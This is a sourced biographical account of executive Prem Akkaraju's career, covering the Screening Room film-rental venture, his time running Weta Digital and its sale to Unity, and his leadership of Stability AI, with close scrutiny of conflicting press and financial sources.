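# Prem Akkaraju's career: from Weta Digital to chief executive of Stability AI

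## Finance, music and the Screening Room, to 2020

Prem Akkaraju is an American media and technology executive who has been chief executive of Stability AI since June 2024. He came to that job by way of banking, music and film. In the mid-2010s he and Sean Parker, who co-founded the music-sharing service Napster and was the first president of Facebook, started the Screening Room, a company that meant to rent new films to homes on the day they opened in cinemas. From 2020 to 2022 he ran Weta Digital, the New Zealand visual effects company that the director Peter Jackson co-founded. (Since a sale in 2021 the effects studio has used the name Wētā FX.)

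Stability AI develops generative models, AI systems that learn from many examples to produce new images, sound, video or text. Its best-known product is Stable Diffusion, an image generator from 2022. The company published the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that others could run and adapt it.

The sources for Akkaraju's career vary considerably in quality. Almost all those for the years before 2016 are biographies issued by his employers, and a company introducing a new chief executive has strong reason to make his earlier jobs sound important. Patents establish names and dates, but not that anybody built the invention or that it worked. Trade newspapers covered the Screening Room closely but relied on unnamed sources. For the later companies there are also securities filings, where false statements carry legal penalties, and court rulings, which concern the companies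 more than Akkaraju. His interviews are the best source for his opinions, but they are weak evidence of his results.

### Early posts

The fullest account of Akkaraju's early career is a biography Weta issued in June 2020, which appears in Animation Magazine's *Weta Launches Animated Originals Division; Prem Akkaraju Named CEO*. According to the biography, he started as a financial analyst in the media and entertainment group at the investment bank Salomon Brothers. He then became a principal at JPMorgan Entertainment Partners, which Weta described as the largest entertainment fund on Wall Street at the time. He next joined SFX Entertainment, an electronic dance music company, as chief content officer. He oversaw its live and recorded festivals and was executive producer of two films about one of them, Tomorrowland. He also has an MBA from Columbia Business School.

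Weta gave no dates for these posts. The unsigned biography on IMDb's *Prem Akkaraju* page lists the same posts, also without dates, and is too close to Weta's version to count as independent confirmation.

Variety, which broke the news of the Screening Room in March 2016, listed two employers that Weta later left out, the investment firm InterMedia Partners and the British music company Sanctuary. A longer follow-up in Variety described him as Sanctuary's global head of operations and credited him with helping to guide its 2007 sale to Universal Music. Pollstar's *Universal Cuts Sanctuary Deadwood* confirmed the sale, put the price at £44.5 million and described how Universal then shut Sanctuary's loss-making British record label, but it did not mention Akkaraju. The claim that he helped guide the sale therefore rests on Variety, which may well have got it from the Screening Room. The two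 Variety articles also gave him different titles at SFX, first "partner" and then chief content officer.

SFX filed for bankruptcy protection at the start of February 2016, about five weeks before the Screening Room became public. Variety wrote that Akkaraju was "previously" at SFX, while Engadget's *Napster founder is making a day-and-date movie release service* called him an SFX executive in the present tense. Variety is the more reliable source, since it did the original reporting and Engadget's short item was based on its story. The director Ron Howard and the producer Brian Grazer said in a statement, which Fortune printed in March 2016, that they had met "Sean and Prem" about the Screening Room the year before, so he was working on the new company in partnership with Parker by 2015. None of these accounts gives the date he left SFX, and he could have held both jobs for a time.

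### How the Screening Room would have worked

In 2016 a big studio film normally played only in cinemas for its first 90 days or so, a period the trade calls the theatrical window. Bordwell (2016), in *Weaponized VOD, at $50 a pop*, explained that studios sell the same film repeatedly at falling prices, starting with the people who will pay most to see it early, and that the cinema run gives the film the publicity on which its later sales depend. Some independent distributors already offered films at home on the day they opened in cinemas, a practice called day-and-date release, but the major studios did not. Universal had come closest in 2011, when it planned to offer the comedy *Tower Heist* at home for about $60 three weeks after its opening, but it dropped the idea when cinema chains threatened not to show the film.

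A luxury version of what Akkaraju and Parker wanted did exist. Prima Cinema rented first-run films to homes for $500 each, to customers who had paid $35,000 for its equipment. The Screening Room's offer was for a far larger public:

- The customer would pay about $150 for a set-top box with anti-piracy technology.
- Each new film would cost $50 to rent, from the day it opened in cinemas, and the customer would have 48 hours to watch it.
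- Each rental would come with two free tickets to see the same film in a cinema, where the customer might also buy popcorn and drinks.

The $150 figure appears in nearly all the coverage. TheWrap's *James Cameron Slams Screening Room Again* (2016) gives about $200, and a later Screen Daily article gives "$150m", which is plainly a misprint.

It is less clear who would have received the $50. Variety reported, from people who had heard the pitch, that as much as $20 would go to the cinema, 20% ($10) to the film's distributor and 10% ($5) to the Screening Room. These shares add up to $35 at most, and Variety did not account for the other $15. Business Insider's *Hollywood is fighting billionaire Sean Parker's plan to let you rent movies* gave the same split in 2017 and did not account for it either. The money could have paid for the free tickets, but neither outlet made that connection.

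The 20% may also have been a mistake. Variety described the distributor's cut as "also believed to be 20%" just after giving the cinema's as $20, which is 40% of the fee. If Variety meant $20 for the distributor too, only $5 is unaccounted for. TheWrap's *Sean Parker's Screening Room Rebrands to SR Labs, Gets New CEO* gave those figures in 2020, with $20 each for cinemas and distributors. In a third account, *Peter Jackson Thinks Screening Room Will Inject Billions into the Film Industry* (Huddleston, 2016), the company keeps about 10% and studios and cinemas share the rest. This accounts for the whole fee but does not specify how studios and cinemas would divide their share. The company did not publish its terms, and they may have changed from one meeting to the next.

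### Supporters

Akkaraju was chief executive and Parker the main investor. They recruited Jeff Blake, a former head of marketing and distribution at Sony Pictures, as an adviser and Skip Brittenham, a leading Hollywood lawyer, to represent them. The company's leaders and representatives flew to Philadelphia to pitch to the head of Comcast, which owns Universal, and to China to pitch to Dalian Wanda, the parent of the AMC cinema chain. It is hard to say how the two founders divided this work, because reporters treated the Screening Room as Parker's company and the main articles of 2016 name Akkaraju without quoting him.

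Steven Spielberg, Martin Scorsese, J.J. Abrams, Howard, Grazer and Jackson all supported the plan. Sweeting, in *Proposed Day-and-Date VOD Service Gains A-list Backers*, cited a report that the film-makers among the early backers had all received shares in the company, though not all had invested money. Even so, Jackson's support carried some weight because he had firmly opposed the *Tower Heist* plan in 2011, as Screen Daily pointed out.

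Jackson also made the most detailed case for the Screening Room. He thought the film industry was "dying, slowly", and Huddleston noted in support that ticket sales had dropped by roughly 300 million between 2002 and 2014 while higher prices kept revenue up. Jackson estimated that the Screening Room could bring studios and cinemas another $8.5 billion a year if 20 million households joined and each rented 12 films a year.

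On Jackson's assumptions, 20 million households would rent an average of 12 films a year, or 240 million in total. At $50 a rental, they would spend $12 billion a year, an average of $600 per household. That is more than all North American cinemas took in 2015, a record year, when Variety put their takings at just over $11 billion. Jackson's $8.5 billion for studios and cinemas together works out at about $35 a rental, whereas Variety's split would give them $30 and TheWrap's $40.

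Jackson's evidence of demand was the company's own survey. Most regular cinema-goers said they would not be interested. In the target group, which Jackson described as 25- to 39-year-olds stuck at home, 70% said they would spend $50. If both answers held, almost all the rental income would be new. But Huddleston's article gives neither the number of people surveyed nor the wording of the question, and being willing to pay $50 for one film does not show that someone would pay for twelve a year. Lawrence Bender, the producer of *Pulp Fiction*, who had asked to invest, told Miller (2016) in *Will Napster co-founder Sean Parker's Screening Room disrupt the film industry?* that he was "extremely confident" cinema attendance would not suffer.

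### Opponents

The National Association of Theatre Owners, the cinema owners' trade body, objected to any intermediary. It argued that new release models should be worked out by studios and cinemas, "not by a third party". Its president, John Fithian, repeated the point around the time of CinemaCon, the association's annual convention in Las Vegas, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Watch newly released movies at home CinemaCon 2016 takes up the debate* (2016). The Cinemark chain defended the theatrical window, arguing that a film's value in every later market depends on its success in cinemas.

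The most careful criticism came from the Art House Convergence, an association that represented 600 theatres and allied businesses. Bordwell printed its open letter in full. The association set aside the question of day-and-date release, since many of its members already showed films that were available at home, and went after this particular scheme. (Bordwell, who knew the group, warned that many members disliked day-and-date release all the same.)

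The association's main worry was piracy. The studios had made cinemas convert to secure digital projection, partly to stop copying, at a cost of more than $100,000 a screen. It feared that a customer at home could now point a $40 camera at the television and upload a near-perfect copy the same day. It also saw nothing to stop the owner of a bar or an apartment block from buying a box and running an unlicensed cinema.

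The letter also raised awkward questions about money. If several cinemas in a town were showing the film, which would get the $20? Would a cinema that opened the film receive more than one that got it weeks later, and who would audit the payments? A cinema that let in two people on free tickets would still owe the distributor a percentage of the box office, so who would pay the cinema for the seats? The Screening Room could have answered these practical questions, but the following year's coverage shows no sign that it did so publicly. The association urged studios to withhold all their films from the service.

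Christopher Nolan and James Cameron were the leading opponents among directors, and both argued that films should first be shown only in cinemas. Cameron, the director of *Avatar*, told cinema owners at CinemaCon in April 2016 that "movies need to be exclusively in theaters on their initial release", whatever the people behind the Screening Room might say. He later joined the board of Stability AI, which Akkaraju now runs.

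### Why nobody signed

Early on, Variety's sources said Universal, Fox and Sony were seriously interested. Disney opposed the plan from the start, Paramount told Miller it had made no decision, and the head of Warner Bros., Kevin Tsujihara, spoke in favour of an exclusive run in cinemas. Akkaraju and Parker promoted the service at CinemaCon in 2016 and 2017. By then Business Insider was calling it a probable flop.

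Timing was the largest obstacle. Cinemas and studios earn most of a film's box office in its first two weeks, which is when the Screening Room wanted to compete with them. Cinemas could also punish a studio that agreed. The Regal chain refused to show any film without an exclusive run of roughly 90 days, so a studio that tried the service with a major release stood to lose Regal's screens for that film. In return, the studio would get $10 or $20 a rental from a company that had no customers yet.

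The studios wanted to rent films to homes sooner, but on different terms. Fox and Warner Bros. reportedly considered charging $30 for a film 30 days after its opening. TheWrap's *Big Studios Consider the Unthinkable* reported that studios were negotiating directly with the chains, leaving little for a middleman to do. If the studios needed a partner, they already had Apple's iTunes, and about three other start-ups were making similar pitches. The Screening Room also wanted to be the only such service, an awkward demand for Universal, whose parent company sold films through its own cable network. The payment meant to win over the cinemas also put off at least one studio. According to an unnamed Business Insider source, that studio's head said the Screening Room could pay the cinemas out of its own cut: "We're not going to share anything with the theaters."

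The Screening Room's best hope among cinema chains was AMC. In early 2016 the company's representatives were telling studio executives that a deal with AMC was almost final, and Fortune wrote that the chain had reportedly signed on. A year later Business Insider's sources said that the company no longer had a deal. AMC did not confirm one to Variety, the Los Angeles Times or Business Insider, so there may never have been a signed agreement. A meeting with the cinema owners' association also fell through, because the association refused the Screening Room's request to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Its only reason for attending would have been to tell its members what it heard.

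Screening Room never launched, according to the Los Angeles Times' April 2020 article *Amid coronavirus theater closures, Sean Parker's controversial Screening Room returns, sort of*.

### SR Labs and the patents

That month, with cinemas closed by the pandemic, the company changed its name to SR Labs and announced $27.5 million in new equity financing. Neither TheWrap nor Screen Daily named the investors. Man Jit Singh, a former president of Sony Pictures Home Entertainment, became chief executive, and Akkaraju moved up to executive chairman.

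SR Labs also changed its business, offering studios and cinemas secure technology for delivering films to theatres as well as homes. Akkaraju said its aim was "the most cost-effective platform for digital delivery of secure high-bandwidth video formats". The company claimed to match or beat the industry's standards at a fraction of the price, but neither outlet covering the announcement reported any customers or tests.

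SR Labs did have patents. Patent Leaderboard's *Prem Akkaraju* page, which compiles US patent records, lists 21 that name him as an inventor. Most concern ways to detect or prevent misuse of a film after it has reached the customer's home. Judging by their titles, the inventions include pairing the box with another device, monitoring its location and which phones are nearby, playing sound signals, and looking for patterns of use that resemble those of known violators. Others cover digital credentials and account checks. The location and phone monitoring seem intended to address the art-house owners' fear that a box would be used in a bar, but none of the titles mentions a camera pointed at the screen.

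The published patent counts differ mainly because of their dates. In 2020 both SR Labs and Weta reported 11 US patents and 25 "global" ones. The US patent office had granted 11 of the 21 US patents by November 2019, and it granted the other ten between September 2020 and May 2025. An inventor normally needs a separate patent in each country, so the 25 foreign patents do not represent 25 further inventions. The 21 US patents have only 12 different titles among them. Some online sources give a total of 26, which matches neither count.

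Akkaraju shared most of this work. Giorgio Vanzini is a co-inventor on the first 11 patents, and James Baldwin, the company's chief technology officer, is a co-inventor on eight of them. Parker is named on one patent, for an account verification system. The four patents that list Akkaraju alone are for sending digital cinema packages, the files that cinema projectors play, over the internet. They fit the business that SR Labs described in 2020 better than they fit the $50 rental.

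Akkaraju was still executive chairman of SR Labs when he became chief executive of Weta Digital in June 2020. Parker had invested in Weta Digital the year before. Jackson, who had backed the Screening Room for four years, said on appointing Akkaraju that he had "gotten to know Prem well over the past few years".

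## Chief executive of Weta Digital, 2020 to 2022

### Appointment

Parker bought into Weta Digital nine months before Akkaraju became its chief executive. The company announced the investment on September 10, 2019. Jenkins (2019), in *Sean Parker Invests in the Peter Jackson VFX Studio Behind ‘Avatar’*, reported that Weta called the sum "significant" but did not disclose it. Bevin (2020), in *Sean Parker increases stake in Weta Digital*, put the stake at 20.24% and wrote that Joe Letteri, the studio's senior visual effects supervisor, had sold out of a 25% holding at the same time. (Letteri must have kept or regained some shares, since a filing from the 2021 sale lists him as a shareholder.)

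In June 2020, Weta announced Akkaraju's appointment and named Parker vice chairman of the board. Akkaraju was the first chief executive in the company's 25 years, according to Screen Daily. Until then, Letteri had led the studio as a company director. Akkaraju had worked with Parker for at least five years and Jackson had backed their company, so either man could have proposed him, but neither has publicly said that he did.

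His starting date is slightly uncertain. Unity (2021), the software company that later bought Weta's technology, wrote that he joined "in early 2020". He may have begun work before the announcement, but reports from the time give June, and Unity was writing 17 months later.

On October 7, 2020, New Zealand's Overseas Investment Office (2020) gave Parker's company, Weta Holdings, permission to buy 5,569,620 new shares, which raised the stake of Parker and his associates to almost one third of Weta. Parker had probably applied before Akkaraju's appointment, because the case number begins with 2019. Nick Perry of the Associated Press found from company records that Jackson and his collaborators Fran Walsh and Philippa Boyens owned just over two-thirds. Akkaraju therefore ran a company that Jackson's group controlled, with his own business partner as the main outside investor.

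During the pandemic Weta Digital also added three directors: Tom Staggs, a former chief operating officer of Disney; Jeff Huber, a former senior vice president at Google; and Ken Kamins, who had represented Jackson and Walsh since 1992. It opened offices in Los Angeles and San Francisco at the same time. Akkaraju said the new directors positioned Weta for "exponential growth".

### The workplace inquiry

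In the months after Akkaraju's appointment, 1 News, the news division of state broadcaster TVNZ, reported claims of bullying, sexism and harassment at Weta. It eventually gathered testimony from more than 50 current and former staff, according to Cartoon Brew's *Weta Digital’s Head Of HR Quits Amid Inquiry*. Weta commissioned an independent inquiry in September 2020. An earlier Cartoon Brew report named Akkaraju and the owners among those who commissioned it. The company apologised for any distress but said the complaints "do not reflect the Weta Digital of today".

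Miriam Dean, a Queen's Counsel (senior barrister), led the inquiry. A 2022 1News report mistakenly calls her "Maria Dean", but she signed her summary "Miriam Dean". That summary, in *Independent Review of Workplace Culture for Weta Digital* (Dean, 2020), is the best source for her findings.

Dean spent 11 weeks on the review and finished on December 22, 2020. She interviewed more than 200 current and former crew, managers, executives and owners, read statements from 35 crew, and used a survey that 65% of the crew had answered. She concentrated on current complaints and culture but could look into older complaints, and some of the incidents went back to 2001.

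Dean received 80 complaints of bullying, 120 of other inappropriate conduct and 19 of sexual harassment. The behaviour included screaming, belittling comments, withholding information to stop a colleague from excelling, and unwelcome touching. Women made up a quarter of the workforce and held few of the top posts. Crew had also circulated pornography on Weta's internal systems. Dean thought this had probably ended in 2014 and had certainly ended by 2018.

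Dean rejected the word "toxic", which news reports had used. She found a problem "in pockets of the organisation" and counted as many as 56 distinct workplace cultures. She said she had heard no such complaints from the other 1,300 crew. This is weak reassurance, because she had not interviewed most of them and thought that people kept quiet for fear of losing their next contract. RNZ's *Weta Digital 'often asks too much, does not consult' workers* (2020) called the review "highly critical", which is fair, because it found the company's systems inadequate to protect its staff.

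Dean attributed much of the trouble to Weta's growth from a few hundred people working on one film at a time to 1,500 working on 15 or more, without the management to match. The company had no code of conduct or written statement of values, its complaints register was incomplete, and only about half the crew expected the human resources department to respond fairly. Managers sometimes tolerated bad behaviour because they needed the skills of the person responsible.

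Her 17 recommendations included a code of conduct, formal board meetings with minutes, a restructured executive team, more open promotions and a review of pay, particularly the gap between men and women. The first was for the chief executive to lead a "top-to-bottom overhaul" of the culture with the crew's involvement.

The summary does not name Akkaraju. He had been chief executive for about six months when Dean finished, so he cannot have been responsible for most of the history she described, but she did not break the complaints down by year, and some may date from his time. The NZ Herald quoted him thanking Dean and saying that "we will be working through the implementation of the recommendations". During the inquiry, he had told staff by email that Brendan Keys, the head of human resources, was retiring after more than six years and that the company was looking for a successor. Neither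 Keys nor Weta would discuss the reason for his retirement with TVNZ.

Dean noted that some of the changes were already under way. It is not clear how many of the 17 changes Weta completed under Akkaraju. 1News covered the review again in 2022 and repeated the main recommendations, but did not report on progress.

### Weta Animated

On the day it announced Akkaraju's appointment, Weta launched Weta Animated, a production arm that was to make original animated films and series for cinemas and streaming services. The company had never done this before. Animation Magazine called it a long-held dream of Jackson and Walsh, so they had the idea before Akkaraju did. They were to write, produce and direct several of the projects. Akkaraju presented Weta Animated as one part of a "hypergrowth stage", alongside the effects business and new technology.

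The results seem to have been slight. In an April 2022 announcement, Wētā FX (2022), as the studio was by then called, still listed Wētā Animated and Wētā Studios, a second arm for original content, among its achievements. The announcement named several films and series that the studio was working on or had just finished, including the *Avatar* sequels and *The Batman*, but they all belonged to other companies. It named no title from either of the studio's own production arms.

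Akkaraju also has an executive producer credit on *The White Tiger*, Ramin Bahrani's 2021 film for Netflix.

### Renting out Weta's tools

A visual effects studio uses a pipeline, a chain of software that takes a shot from the first models to the finished images. Over 25 years, Weta had written about 100 tools for its pipeline and kept them for its own artists. Under Akkaraju, the company first moved the pipeline onto rented computers and then tried to rent out the tools.

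The first step was a deal with Amazon Web Services, the Amazon business that rents computing power over the internet. Weta would move most of its computing to Amazon's machines under a multi-year agreement, announced in Amazon's *Weta Digital Advances Visual Effects and Animation in the Cloud with AWS* (2020). Artists could work from other countries, and the studio could rent extra capacity for rendering, the heavy computation that turns a digital scene into finished frames. Akkaraju said that Amazon's machine learning and data analysis would help Weta finish projects "faster and more cost effectively". The announcement did not include any plan to sell Weta's software.

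On June 17, 2021, Weta Digital (2021) announced WetaM, a subscription service that would put its tools inside Maya, Autodesk's widely used 3D program. A new software division would run the service. Akkaraju called WetaM "the first step in the democratization of VFX and animation production".

In August Weta followed it with WetaH, a similar service for SideFX's program Houdini. Thacker (2021) reported in *Weta Digital unveils WetaH* that WetaH would offer mainly simulation software, including Loki, which Weta used to calculate how physical materials move. Weta planned invitation-only trials of both services by the end of 2021 but had not announced prices.

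Neither service seems to have gone on general sale. In a thread on SideFX's user forum called *is houdini now using weta digital's proprietary solvers?*, Jason Iversen, a technology supervisor at Wētā FX, confirmed that only Weta used the software. Another user expected that WetaH "will come at some point". The planned date for the trial had already passed, since the person who started the thread only joined the forum in March 2022. A forum thread is thin evidence, and some invited users may have had access. The obvious explanation for the apparent lack of a release is that Weta no longer owned the tools.

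The arrangement with Amazon lasted longer. SHOOTonline's *Wētā FX and Amazon Web Services agree to develop AI tools* (2025) shows the two companies starting new work together more than three years after Akkaraju stopped being chief executive.

### The sale to Unity

Unity, a San Francisco company, makes software for building video games and other interactive 3D graphics. It agreed on November 7, 2021 to buy Weta's technology, announced the deal two days later and completed it on December 1. By its own account it acquired:

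- dozens of tools, among them Loki and the hair and fur program Barbershop, and the pipeline that connected them;
- 275 engineers who built and maintained the software;
- a data platform that let hundreds of artists work on the same material;
- a library of thousands of digital assets.

Unity bought only part of Weta Digital, although it headlined its announcement "Unity Announces Intent to Acquire Weta Digital". According to Unity's *Form 8-K* (2021), a filing with the US securities regulator, it bought "certain assets" from Weta Digital Limited. Jackson and the other owners kept the effects studio, with its artists and film contracts, under the name Wētā FX. ETCentric's *Unity to Acquire Tech Division of Peter Jackson’s Weta Digital* put the studio's staff at about 1,700. Akkaraju stayed on as chief executive of Wētā FX.

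Wētā FX still needed the software and the engineers who maintained it, so it remained closely tied to Unity. The engineers became Unity employees, and Unity contracted them back to the studio. Wētā FX also had subscription rights to the tools, and Unity expected the studio to become its largest customer in film and television.

The announced price was $1.625 billion, with $1 billion in cash and $625 million in Unity stock. In its filing on the day of closing, Unity listed the final price as $1 billion in cash and 3,468,362 shares, without a dollar value for the shares. Valued at the announced $625 million, the shares were worth about $180 each. Unity (2021) repeated the $1.625 billion figure in its closing announcement, but the stock's value to the sellers depended on Unity's share price on the day of closing and on when they sold.

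Akkaraju said the sale was a way to give other artists the studio's tools, and that he was confident Unity could take them to "a broader market". This had also been the purpose of WetaM and WetaH. Unity planned to offer the tools by online subscription and keep them compatible with Maya and Houdini. In effect, Unity took over his plan before Weta had shown that anybody would pay for the service.

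Some later biographies say Akkaraju founded a business called "Weta Cloud" and sold it for the full price. It would be more accurate to say that he started Weta's cloud business and was chief executive when the company sold its technology. Unity's announcement calls him "the creator of Weta's cloud commercial service", but neither it nor Unity's filing at closing mentions a "Weta Cloud". The seller was Weta Digital Limited, and most of what it sold long predated his tenure. Unity described tools and techniques that Weta had developed over more than 20 years. The cloud services had been public for less than six months and had no announced price.

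Akkaraju still played a substantial part in the deal. Jackson later said he had been "instrumental in establishing Wētā's partnership with Unity". However, Jackson's group held the controlling stake, and an investment bank, the Raine Group, was Weta's exclusive financial adviser.

### Removal as chief executive

On April 5, 2022, Wētā FX announced an office in Vancouver for an initial 75 artists, its first dedicated effects office outside New Zealand. Akkaraju, who usually spoke for the company, talked about finding talent "in more locations around the world". He was no longer chief executive five weeks later.

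Wētā FX said that Akkaraju, who lived in Los Angeles, was no longer worldwide chief executive because the company would benefit from leadership based in New Zealand to manage its crew of almost 2,000. He remained a shareholder and a director. Jackson said the company was "incredibly grateful" to him for the Unity partnership.

1News' *Wētā FX's chief executive Prem Akkaraju steps down* (2022) dates the change to May 12. The statement presents the change as the company's decision about who should run the business, and Akkaraju kept his seat on the board. It does not support the article's headline, which suggests that he resigned, or its first sentence, which says that he left the company altogether.

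A spokesperson told 1News that his departure had nothing to do with Dean's review. No evidence contradicts this, and she had finished the review 17 months earlier. The official reason is plausible, since nearly all the crew worked in Wellington and there were several hundred more of them than when he arrived. But Akkaraju had been based in Los Angeles for most of his tenure, and the company had opened executive offices there, so his location alone does not explain why the owners acted in May 2022. The sale may have changed what they wanted from a chief executive, since it left them with an effects studio to run and no software to sell. Neither the company nor Akkaraju gave a fuller account at the time.

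### The end of the Unity agreement

Unity's plans for the tools did not work out. John Riccitiello, the chief executive who had bought them, stepped down in October 2023 after a dispute with game developers over prices, and his successor began what the company called a "reset". On November 25, Unity and Wētā FX agreed to end their service agreement from December 10, according to a Wētā FX statement in Pixelsham's *Unity Software to cut 3.8% of staff in ‘company reset’* (2023).

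Unity cut 265 jobs as a result, close to the 275 engineers who had moved across two years earlier, though they may not all have been the same people. Engadget's *Unity cuts 265 jobs as part of a company 'reset'* reported that the affected employees had a week to finish their work, and that Wētā FX intended to hire as many of them as it could. Unity kept ownership of the technology, and Wētā FX could continue using it. Game World Observer's *Unity to lay off 265 employees at its VFX subsidiary Weta* (2023), citing Unity's filing, reported that the two companies also amended their intellectual property rights.

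According to its annual report for that year (Unity, 2023), Unity had valued its contract with Wētā FX at $200 million and was charging that cost against its profits gradually, with almost seven years left at the end of 2022. When the contract ended, Unity had to charge the remainder at once, which added about $121 million to its expenses. This is the closest thing in the report to a write-down of the Weta purchase.

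Ending the contract also increased Unity's revenue by about $99 million, because Wētā FX exchanged its subscription for a permanent licence. Unity had already recorded most of this money as payment in advance, and could now count it all as revenue in a single quarter. Unity also announced that it would stop developing its "artistry tools", which presumably included Weta's.

Unity did not write down its goodwill, the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets. It reported total goodwill of $3.17 billion at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The unchanged figure does not show that the Weta purchase paid off, because companies test goodwill across a whole business unit, and the value of Unity's other operations could offset a loss on one acquisition.

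The deal was much better for the sellers than for the buyer. Weta Digital Limited received $1 billion in cash, and its owners kept the studio. After 2023 the studio also had a permanent licence to the tools it had sold and a chance to rehire the engineers.

The value of the stock is harder to establish because it depended heavily on when Weta sold the shares, if it did. A second filing, Unity's *Form 8-K* (2021) of December 14, registered all 3,468,362 shares for resale but does not show whether or when Weta sold them. Judging by the share-price index in Unity's annual report, the stock ended 2022 at about $29, which would have made the whole holding worth roughly $100 million.

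Akkaraju's own return is unknown. The agreement in a filing by Unity (2021) lists four shareholders of the seller: the Film Property Trust, Parker's Weta Holdings, Letteri, and an entity called Weta Principal Fund. Akkaraju is not among them, so he must have either held any stake he had then through one of them or acquired his shares in Wētā FX later. He had been out of the chief executive's job for 18 months when Unity ended the agreement.

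## Chief executive of Stability AI since June 2024

### The company he took over

Akkaraju became chief executive of Stability AI two years after Wētā FX replaced him. Stable Diffusion had helped Stability AI raise $101 million in 2022 at a valuation of $1 billion. The Information reported that the company then struggled to make money from software it gave away, especially once rivals such as OpenAI and Midjourney emerged.

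Emad Mostaque, who co-founded the company in 2019, resigned as chief executive and left the board on March 22, 2024. Stability AI announced that he was leaving "to pursue decentralized AI", and Mostaque wrote that the decision was his own. *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny* (Metz and Bergen, 2024) described months of quarrels with investors and the loss of many senior staff. Coatue Management, one of the largest investors, had sent a letter calling for him to step down. The board made Shan Shan Wong, the chief operating officer, and Christian Laforte, the chief technology officer, interim co-chief executives while it looked for a permanent chief executive.

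The figures for the company's finances that spring all come from the press. Reuters' *Stability AI discusses sale amid cash crunch, The Information reports* (2024) gives revenue of less than $5 million in the first quarter of 2024, a loss of more than $30 million, and close to $100 million in unpaid bills. Stability AI did not immediately respond to Reuters. The Decoder's *Stability AI gets new CEO and funding* says the company owed all $100 million to cloud providers, but Reuters describes the creditors as "cloud computing providers and others". The company had also talked to at least one possible buyer. Some insiders thought it had little chance of surviving without a quick sale or new money, according to a Forbes report summarised by The Decoder.

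### The June 2024 rescue

Akkaraju joined Stability AI as both an investor and its chief executive. Before the deal was final, Palazzolo named him as a member of the investor group in *Stability AI in Talks to Raise Money From Group Including Sean Parker*. Stability AI (2024) announced the investment and his appointment together on June 25, 2024. The institutional investors were Greycroft, Coatue, Sound Ventures, Lightspeed Venture Partners and O'Shaughnessy Ventures. The individual investors were Parker, Akkaraju, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the venture capitalist Robert Nelsen.

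Stability AI did not say how much the investors had put in, or how much of it was Akkaraju's. The commonly cited figure of $80 million comes from Reuters' *Cash-strapped Stability AI raises $80 million with new CEO and board* (2024), which attributed it to one person familiar with the matter. The Wall Street Journal reported the same amount, perhaps from the same source.

The Journal is also the source of what is known about the debts. According to SiliconANGLE's (2024) account of its report, the investors persuaded suppliers to forgive more than $100 million that Stability AI already owed. The suppliers also released it from $300 million in future commitments, largely for cloud computing. On paper this relief was worth five times the new investment, although the company also gave up the computing that the $300 million would have bought. The company's announcement did not mention the debts.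 Akkaraju later said he had made the deals through "alignment of interests", which does not explain what the suppliers got in return. They may have expected to recover very little if Stability AI went bankrupt.

The deal also changed who controlled the company. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Sean Parker and Prem Akkaraju Represented by MTO Corporate Team* (2024), a notice from the two men's law firm, says it would bring "new leadership and control". The Information expected the deal to shrink some earlier investors' stakes and possibly lower the company's valuation. British company records show that on October 28, 2024, Mostaque stopped being a "person with significant control" of the London company, a status that usually means holding more than a quarter of the shares or votes. An American company, Stability AI, Inc., replaced him.

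Parker became executive chairman, which made Stability AI the third company where he and Akkaraju had worked together. The other directors were Akkaraju, Dana Settle of Greycroft and Colin Bryant of Coatue. Wong and Laforte returned to their previous jobs.

James Cameron, who had spoken against the Screening Room in 2016, joined Stability AI's board in September 2024. Akkaraju had called him during the rescue to ask whether he agreed that the company "was worth looking at", according to Hays (2024), in *Stability AI’s new CEO, hired six months ago, says business growing*. The two men were connected through Weta's work on the *Avatar* films.

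### Growth, debt and the British accounts

Akkaraju gave his first progress report at a Fortune conference on December 9, 2024. He said the business had seen "triple digit growth" and now had "a clean balance sheet, no debt, nothing". He would not disclose revenue, and Hays did not report what period the growth covered. Settle, who was on stage with him and whose firm had invested, called the turnaround "a miracle".

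The London company, Stability AI Ltd, has to file annual accounts, which allow a partial check. *Company Overview for STABILITY AI LTD (12295325)*, from the official register at Companies House, gives September 30, 2025 as the deadline for the 2024 accounts. The company filed them on December 27, nearly three months late. *Stability Ai Ltd*, a page from the business data service Endole, gives the main figures and their change from the year before. The 2023 column below is calculated from those changes.

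| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash | £3.29M | £19.05M |
| Total assets | £12.26M | £23.47M |
| Total liabilities | £55.86M | £65.18M |
| Net assets | −£43.60M | −£41.71M |

The accounts partly support the claim about growth. Turnover in 2024 was £43.93 million, or about $56 million at that year's average exchange rate. If The Information was right that the first quarter brought in less than $5 million, the other three must have averaged at least $17 million each. Revenue at least doubled in 2024 if the 2023 figure was $28 million or less, which seems likely given the low revenue reported for the first quarter of 2024.

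Endole lists no turnover figure for 2023. The company changed its accounting date, so its accounts for that year cover only the nine months from April to December, and it filed them under an exemption for small companies. Endole also doesn't show where the 2024 turnover came from. A single large licence or payments from the American parent could account for much of it.

The claim about debt is harder to reconcile with the accounts. Three weeks after Akkaraju spoke, the London company had liabilities of £65.18 million, almost three times its assets. "Liabilities" is a broader term than "debt" and includes ordinary bills, taxes, money owed to a parent company and customer payments for work not yet done. Akkaraju may therefore have been right that the company had no loans or overdue bills, but "clean" is a generous description of a balance sheet on which liabilities exceeded assets by £41.71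 million.

It is also odd that liabilities rose by £9.32 million in a year when suppliers reportedly forgave more than $100 million in bills. Another company in the group may have owed some of those bills, or the American parent may have lent the investors' money to the London company, which would record the loan as a liability. The two years may also not be comparable, since the 2024 accounts include the London company's subsidiaries and the 2023 accounts may not.

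The accounts leave out the American parent, so they cover only part of Akkaraju's company. They list 59 employees, whereas The Decoder put the staff at about 170 in June 2024. Endole does not show a profit or loss.

### From image models to professional tools

In late 2023, before Akkaraju arrived, Stability AI began charging business customers for its most advanced models, according to Nicol-Schwarz, a reporter at the technology news site Sifted. By December it was selling subscriptions for commercial use, starting at $20 a month.

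In June 2024 Parker named four areas for growth: services for software developers, custom models for large companies, production tools for everyone from independent creators to major studios, and consumer apps. Akkaraju was most specific about film, saying the company could lead "the real convergence of generative AI and studio content".

The company has since narrowed its range. In 2024 it described itself as a developer of image, language, code and audio models. Its homepage menu now lists audio, image, video and 3D, with no language or code models, and the page opens with its music and sound tools. The company offers marketing departments, game developers and film-makers both software and help with their projects. In *Universal, Warner and Sony just bought into an AI model*, Dina (2026) also judged the new business narrower than the old one.

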